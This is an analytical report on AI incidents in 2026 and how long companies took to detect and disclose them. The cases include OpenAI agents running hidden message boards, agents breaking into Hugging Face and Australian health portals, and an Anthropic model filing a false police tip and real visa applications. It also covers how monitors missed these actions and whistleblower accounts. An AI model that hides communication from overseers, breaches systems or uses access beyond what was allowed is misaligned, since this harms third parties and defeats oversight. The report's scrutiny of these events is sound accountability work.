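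By the end of June, people at OpenAI had probably come across agents' message boards three times: in Artifactory in late May, on the wiki on 21 June, and in Artifactory again on 27 June. Any one of these could look like a curiosity, but together they would have suggested that agents kept inventing ways to communicate and that clearing one board wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI hasn't said that anyone connected them before the break-in.

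It is less clear when senior people heard about the wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says OpenAI officials learned of it "weeks ago". If that means at least two weeks before the story broke on 4 September, they knew by about 21 August. The public found out 75 days after the visit from OpenAI's network, and only because outside researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages.

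*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

### What Congress and the outside investigators heard

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking for a timeline of the Hugging Face incident, the logs, and answers to a list of questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Mowshowitz says OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and argues that question 13 clearly covered the wiki. The reply didn't mention the wiki. Nolan reports that Representative Pat Ryan, who had also written to OpenAI, said they had asked whether the company knew of similar cases and it had refused to answer.

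On 2 September, before the wiki story came out, Casar called OpenAI's reply insufficient (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Casar's follow-up letter listed questions that OpenAI had left open, including whether it had identified every unauthorised action its models took. Both lawmakers complained of missing answers, but neither said that OpenAI had falsely denied knowing of other cases. If Reuters is right about when officials learned of the wiki, though, the company already had an example to give the lawmakers.

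OpenAI largely set the limits of the outside investigation. It asked the investigators to cover 26 June to 13 July, a period that began four days after the main wiki activity ended. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

Within those limits, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR wrote that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR also praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

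The investigators heard hints of a wider problem. A footnote in METR's report records that several OpenAI researchers said the models had been making various improvised message boards since at least May. Following this up was outside the questions agreed for the investigation.

METR can largely confirm what the agents did in July, but it didn't examine who at OpenAI knew about the earlier activity. Its researchers hadn't seen the company's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing of the failures.

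### Research finding or security incident

OpenAI said on 5 September that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", which it wrote about in publications such as system cards. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already documented in its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. It considered the Hugging Face case different because the agents had damaged the security of two companies. That case went through the normal process for security incidents, and the public heard about it within a day of the link being made.

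This makes some sense because a company that trains models by trial and error will constantly see them misbehave, and announcing every case would make the serious ones harder to notice. A system card can describe a tendency more usefully than a hundred separate notices.

A general description of a model's tendency doesn't help someone whose website agents are filling with posts. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. By then researchers had found at least ten more affected sites. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the day it found the stolen credentials, so how it labeled an incident seems to have affected whether it told the victim, as well as whether it told the public. The company partly acknowledged this problem when it wrote that it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just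 misalignment properties of our models".

The label probably slowed warnings inside the company too. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki posts, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. This is plausible, since public attention in late June might have made OpenAI's security leaders ask what else their agents were using as a message board. But the on-call staff knew about the Artifactory board on 27 June and still thought the test could continue, so knowing about another board wouldn't have helped unless it also changed their view of the danger.

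Mowshowitz makes a stronger argument for telling people about the wiki. The agents in that episode had harmless search tasks, which contradicts the comforting idea that agents escape only when someone has told them to hack. Anyone who judged the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's August report alone could easily have concluded this.

### Reading a reconstruction made with hindsight

OpenAI's technical report is much more precise about what its agents did than about what its staff did. Its table of key events gives the first message-board post as 17:06 UTC on 12 May and lists dozens of later actions to the minute, but it omits the team's observation in late May and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the main text. Computers record the time of each action automatically, but a company needs emails, chat messages and interviews to date a human warning, and OpenAI hasn't published any. Mowshowitz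 (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains no employee's reasoning, which is what would explain the decision to let the June test run.

The early signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the on-call staff handled 40 alerts in June about agents scanning the network during hacking tests. Letting one more test continue would look like routine practice, but it would look careless if there had been only two such alerts all month. OpenAI hasn't published the number of these alerts, so outsiders can't tell how much the one on 27 June stood out.

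The admissions are probably reliable. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that staff saw the message board in May and let a test continue in June, especially with attorneys general from 15 states asking it to preserve evidence. OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its post than in its technical report. The post says that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the report says they "could have".

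Omissions from OpenAI's report are the bigger risk. Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents, and nine days after the report came out, the wiki story revealed an entire episode missing from it. The wait before the July alert may therefore have been longer than seven to eight weeks, since that count starts from the earliest sighting in Artifactory that OpenAI has disclosed.

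## How long governments waited to hear of incidents in 2026

OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after it discovered the link. But the Australian government waited 83 days to hear that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health data portals. The breach took place on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and OpenAI's first email about it arrived on 10 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that.

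The dates in this case are unusually well documented because the government published its side of the correspondence. In November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

An experimental OpenAI model was meant to use published statistics to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the model had difficulty getting the information and took actions the company hadn't authorised. It got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible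 for the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

The table uses eastern Australian time. Some of the September dates come from two sources. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws on reporting by the Guardian, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) is an Associated Press story.

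| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the fault is real, and the agency's security chief alerts other technology executives | 87 |
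| 15 September | Staff confirm the fault, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is also correct, because it was still late morning that day in California when the agent got in. The common figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using the same time zone for both dates gives 83 days. The Associated Press story gives the date as 18 July, which doesn't fit the emails and is probably a mistake.

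### What a legal deadline would have changed

The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident for 92 days, a delay that can be divided into three parts. The last column concerns an awareness-based deadline, which is counted from when a company learns of an event.

| Part of the wait | Days | Would an awareness-based deadline have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 | No |
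| From OpenAI's record to its email | 29 | Yes |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | No |

If Australia had had New York's 72-hour limit, and 12 August counted as the day OpenAI learned of the breach, the company would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the breach. Under California's 15-day limit, the notice would have been due on 27 August, 69 days after the breach. However, both states' definitions of an incident would probably have excluded the breach, because it didn't injure anyone.

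OpenAI isn't known to have been looking for breaches during most of the first 54 days, which is why this part of the delay was so long. The company found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI linked its agents to that attack on 20 July, so the review can't have started until about a month after the Medicare breach. Without the attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all. The Australian authorities hadn't noticed it either, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why.

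The split between the first two parts is approximate, because the tabled documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it found the breach a week earlier, detection took 47 days and the company then waited 36 days to write.

### Why OpenAI waited

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for how it had handled its response. Its explanation, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, was that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

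OpenAI knew about a fault in a live government website for at least 29 days before the people who could fix it did. The fault was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September. OpenAI had some reason to wait, because it was sorting through an enormous number of records and an agency that receives a vague warning may waste days searching in the wrong place. But a short email in mid-August naming the page and the fault would have been enough for the people responsible to start work.

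OpenAI waited for a full picture before sending its email of 10 September, but on a plain reading the email still needed correcting. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have meant different things by "credentials" in the two documents.

Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was "unacceptable". OpenAI largely agreed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, update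 them regularly, and support mandatory reporting of breaches.

OpenAI later reported that its agents had also used the systems of three other Australian public bodies in June. The review identified all four cases in mid-August. OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Medicare breach became public. OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds for disclosure, but it said the institute's case fell below them because the agents seemed to have retrieved only public material.

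It isn't clear when the warning reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in September, before the breach became public, and said Altman didn't mention it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach at least 20 days before that meeting. Either Altman still hadn't heard, in which case the company was also slow to tell him, or he knew and left the security team to report it by email.

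### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and didn't find the message until a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Technical checks began on the Monday and confirmed the fault on the Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the fault about four days after that.

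The staff who could repair the portal had the warning on the second of these nine days, and work to fix and strengthen the portal was under way by 14 September. But the officials who could warn other countries that OpenAI's agents were breaking into government websites, or demand answers from Altman, were the last to hear.

Services Australia was also slow to take up OpenAI's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. It didn't contact the company until 22 September, 12 days after the email. Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day.

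OpenAI shares the blame for some of this delay because it chose to write to an inbox, where its message queued with tip-offs from strangers. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate would very likely have reached senior officials faster. Governments can shorten this part of the wait without any new law for AI companies by giving them a contact who answers at any hour and is expected to pass serious warnings to senior officials.

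### What Anthropic disclosed in October

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said that if it had found any, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, Anthropic told police in Philadelphia that 81 days earlier one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved killing.

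The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model opened a page about a homicide and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

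Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) puts the notice to the police on 7 October. Detection therefore took 65 to 74 days, and notification another 7 to 16. Notification was quicker than OpenAI's 29 days, though 16 days would be longer than "a matter of days" suggests.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the incident for most of that time. This may be partly because the model's instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but didn't mention submitting forms. A monitor that looked for broken rules could easily have missed the tip.

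The delay did little damage because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the website had forwarded it, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and nobody at Anthropic would have known to stop them.

Anthropic's report also covered the visa applications that prompted the White House's demand for immediate disclosure. According to Hoefer, the model went to the real State Department website after its practice form failed to load, and filed 20 incomplete applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, and that none had been processed when they came to light.

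The dates on which Anthropic found the applications and told the State Department aren't public. By 9 October it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, so the department may have waited up to 161 days to hear of the May application and up to 69 days to hear of those in August. The gap between May and August suggests that nobody at Anthropic noticed the first application in time, since blocking the live site in June or July would have prevented the other 19.

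Anthropic left most of the organisations in its report unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can work out a full set of dates only when the organisation involved speaks publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

### One faulty test setup and four AI companies

AI companies sometimes hire outside firms to run their hacking tests, which adds a step before a warning reaches a government. Irregular, a security company, ran tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in which the models were told they were in a simulation. A setup mistake connected the test machines to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

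In one break-in, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In another, an OpenAI model compromised a website that happened to have the same name as the exercise's target.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the breaches to May and reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. The fault seems to be older, because Anthropic later found a break-in from January in tests that Irregular had also built. If the cause was the same, the setup had been letting models onto the internet for more than five months before Irregular warned the developers.

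Irregular hasn't said publicly when it first noticed the breaches, but it must have known by late July, when it told the developers. If it noticed them as they happened in May, it waited roughly two months to tell its clients. If it noticed only in July, almost all of the delay was the time it took to detect them.

Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it began reviewing its own test transcripts in response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, and found three break-ins that way. Irregular presumably hadn't warned Anthropic before then, and may even have learned of the break-ins from Anthropic's search.

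The four companies then went public at very different speeds:

- Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July.
- OpenAI acknowledged its case by 7 August.
- Meta's case was in the news by 6 August, the date of Maundrill's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026).
- Google's case came out on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's.

Because these companies faced the same problem, their disclosure times offer a rare comparison. If Irregular told them all at about the same time, Google took at least 49 days to tell the public something that Anthropic disclosed within about nine. A difference that large comes from what each company chose to do with the news and has little to do with detection.

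On 7 August, Irregular told Martin that the known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether any other client had been affected. Irregular later said it had already told the relevant developers by then, so it almost certainly knew that Google was affected. Officials who read its answer in August could not tell that a fourth company was involved. No public account gives a date on which any of the four companies told a government about these breaches, and officials may have learned of them from the news.

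Anthropic's quick disclosure also had a drawback, because it left out one break-in. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent to save time. The search missed a group of transcripts, including the one with the January break-in. Anthropic found these in August, while preparing material for METR, and published the fourth case on 9 September. It had put out an incomplete account and then corrected it. OpenAI now says it should have done the same in Australia. Readers in August had the wrong number of break-ins, but they had known about the problem for weeks.

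A government can avoid some of this delay by running tests itself instead of waiting for a company to report problems. In early August, according to Martin, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of the institute's own tests. The model had set up fake identities online, slipped harmful code into a genuine software project and targeted developers with phishing emails.

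### The delays side by side

The table gives days where the dates are exact and weeks where only the month or part of the month is known.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Who heard, and when | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 54 days | 29 days | 83 days |
| Victorian health data (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | State health department, 10 September | 6–11 weeks | About 4 weeks | 10–14 weeks |
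| New South Wales crime statistics (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | State crime bureau, 18 September | 6–11 weeks | About 5 weeks | 11–16 weeks |
| National health statistics (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | Institute of Health and Welfare, 24 September | 6–11 weeks | About 6 weeks | 12–16 weeks |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 9–11 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 81 days |
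| First visa application (Anthropic) | May | Not public | State Department, by 9 October | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 23 weeks |
| Other 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August | Not public | State Department, by 9 October | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 10 weeks |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | May | Not public | The AI developers, late July | Unknown | Unknown | 7–13 weeks |
| Earlier break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | The affected organisation, by 9 September | 26–35 weeks | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 36 weeks |

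In every case where the discovery date is known, the company took longer to find the incident than to report it. Detection took up about 65 percent of the wait for the first email in the Medicare case and at least 80 percent in the Philadelphia case. A law requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they knew of them would have cut the Medicare delay by only about a third and the Philadelphia delay by a fifth at most. Better monitoring could have saved more time, provided that somebody acted on the alerts.

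The two waits with the most reliable dates lasted 83 and 81 days. Their similarity probably doesn't indicate a typical wait, because each depended heavily on when the company happened to review its records.

### Cases that companies found by looking back

Most of these incidents surfaced because the Hugging Face attack led companies to search their old transcripts. Such searches turn up only what monitors missed at the time, so the results will nearly always show long delays. The table leaves out incidents that monitors caught at once, such as an agent's escape on 20 September, when OpenAI's own system raised an alert within 15 minutes.

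There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because an undiscovered incident has no delay to record. After its first search missed the January break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew of. The false murder tip, which Anthropic considers much less serious, came to light a couple of weeks after the company published that result. OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, so some governments may yet hear about incidents that are a year old.

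The harm in these cases was mostly small. Marles called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive", and the agent may not have had to break in to get it. According to Bot Mutiny, The Record examined old copies of the agency's portal and found that it had allowed guests to run queries without a password since March 2025. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode would count as a hack. These waits are therefore a better guide to incidents that are hard to notice than to destructive ones. If an agent had shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have noticed within minutes, and the government would probably have heard the same day.

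Quiet incidents are still a concern because an agent that copies data or leaves itself a way back in may do no visible damage for months. A company could also take longer to admit a serious incident than a trivial one, because it has more to lose.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases are missing. In August Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container. Casar's congressional office (2026) complained in a follow-up letter of 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

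## What insiders and whistleblowers report

Companies rarely publish warnings that managers softened or ignored, so most evidence of them comes from people who worked there. They have described a few specific warnings, mostly at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. The two best-known resignations of 2026 came with broader complaints that AI companies are moving too fast.

### What OpenAI's board wasn't told

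In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

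The journalist Keach Hagey reported two more specific cases in 2025. In late 2022, Altman told directors that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

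The directors know first-hand what they heard and when. They can only infer whether Altman meant to mislead them, since a busy chief executive could also have been careless or misinformed. But the India case shows that the board could fail to learn of a lapse in safety approval even when directors spent most of a day with the people who ran the company.

OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, answered Toner by citing an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not behind the dismissal. Outsiders can't check how the firm reached that view. According to Tech Brew, which summarised a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the review never produced a written report. The India story has better support, since Microsoft first denied that its tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had.

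### A memo to the board, and two complaints in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. By his account, he first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he also sent it to some board members. He says the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

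OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information, but that he was also told a memo he had shared with the board was a major reason he was fired and not just warned. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. Neither side disputes that the memo reached the board. It took weeks to get there because he went to management first, and any colleague who heard about the warning he received would have had a reason to wait longer.

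Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. If Kokotajlo is right, some warnings reached the public late or in a weaker form, but he gave no example with dates.

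In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

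A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, about OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed restrictive terms from its exit agreements. Such terms can delay a warning even if the company never enforces them, because an employee will probably want to see a lawyer before reporting anything.

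### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon argued that researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not describe a warning that someone had delayed or blocked. If he is right about his colleagues, passing warnings up faster would achieve little, because the people at the top already know about the danger and feel unable to act on it.

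Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a personal reply the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

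Coxon left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, so he had probably seen how late test results came in. But *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care.

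Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's main argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". This is mostly a complaint about late detection, because a company that waits for problems to appear in use will find them after they have started, however quickly staff then report them. The published summaries of his essay don't describe a particular warning that was delayed or blocked. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

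### What former researchers told New York

On 5 October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York City Council. Kokotajlo and Turner were under subpoena. Their evidence, as reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), was more specific in places.

Turner described trying, without success, to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for stricter terms and oversight. By his account, Google signed the deal before its senior policy staff had finished reviewing the proposal. His warning concerned a contract rather than a dangerous test result, but the case shows that a company can make a decision before the right people have finished considering a warning they already have. Turner's account is better evidence of what he sent than of how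 much weight Hassabis gave it.

Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He could have seen this himself, and it affects how soon anyone notices a problem.

Kokotajlo told the council that it took OpenAI "days" to find out about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He left the company in 2024, so he was relying on other people's accounts. OpenAI's own dates support him, but he left out the more important delay. Some staff had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier.

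Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, stressing their focus on safety and the benefits their products already bring (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October, the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups.

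The former employees and OpenAI disagree about the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
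- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak and Wang can testify to what OpenAI told them, but Balesni's explanation is an inference about motive. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its account, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

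Korbak, Wang and Balesni also write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had already left when this fear is supposed to have spread, so the claim is weaker evidence than their account of their own time at the company, which is surprisingly positive. Until the week they were fired, they write, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Balesni had even discussed his work with board members and senior executives.

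If safety researchers could speak freely at the time, the sightings of agents' message boards in May and June more likely went no further because nobody recognised the danger than because somebody suppressed a warning. However, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki, and people outside the safety team may have felt less free to speak.

The rules for talking to outsiders were also unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, and they ask it to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Researchers who don't know what is allowed may check with a lawyer or manager before they send METR anything, which takes time. The three fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside auditors. OpenAI told NPR that it had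 not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

### How an OpenAI employee can raise a concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI safety concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or putting people in the workplace at risk. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society. The policy's examples include emerging risks from a model's new capabilities.

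A misconduct report goes through these steps:

1. An employee tells a manager, the Compliance team, another listed department or the anonymous Integrity Line.
2. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
3. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team. It may also tell the Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.
4. Investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a rule.
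5. Unless there are special circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days of the report.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions with colleagues, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they are, or escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tells an employee who reported anonymously when the review is over.

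This is a sensible question, because when a warning gets stuck, the right people lack information. But the safety procedure has no deadlines, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. The policy also doesn't require a check for conflicts of interest in these cases, so Compliance could seek advice from the same expert who dismissed the concern.

How an employee at OpenAI words a complaint may decide which procedure applies. The company lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an AI safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. If a team skips a required biology test, an employee who reports that the team skipped it on purpose should hear back within 30 days, while one who reports only that the test didn't happen has no such assurance.

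OpenAI's policy bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and it lets staff go to a government authority without telling the company. Staff have much less protection if they go to the press, because the policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

### Other companies and the law

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. The officer had to update the board "regularly" on substantial cases, but the policy set no fixed interval. Reports about the officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors instead. The process covered only breaches, so it might not have suited an employee who thought the company was following its policy but that the policy was too weak.

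California's SB 53 goes further on timing than either company's policy. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee every month. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

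A whistleblower can report a danger that hasn't hurt anyone, including an alarming test result that SB 53's 15-day rule for incidents would miss. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include an evaluator who reads a hacking score, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who comes across a strange message board.

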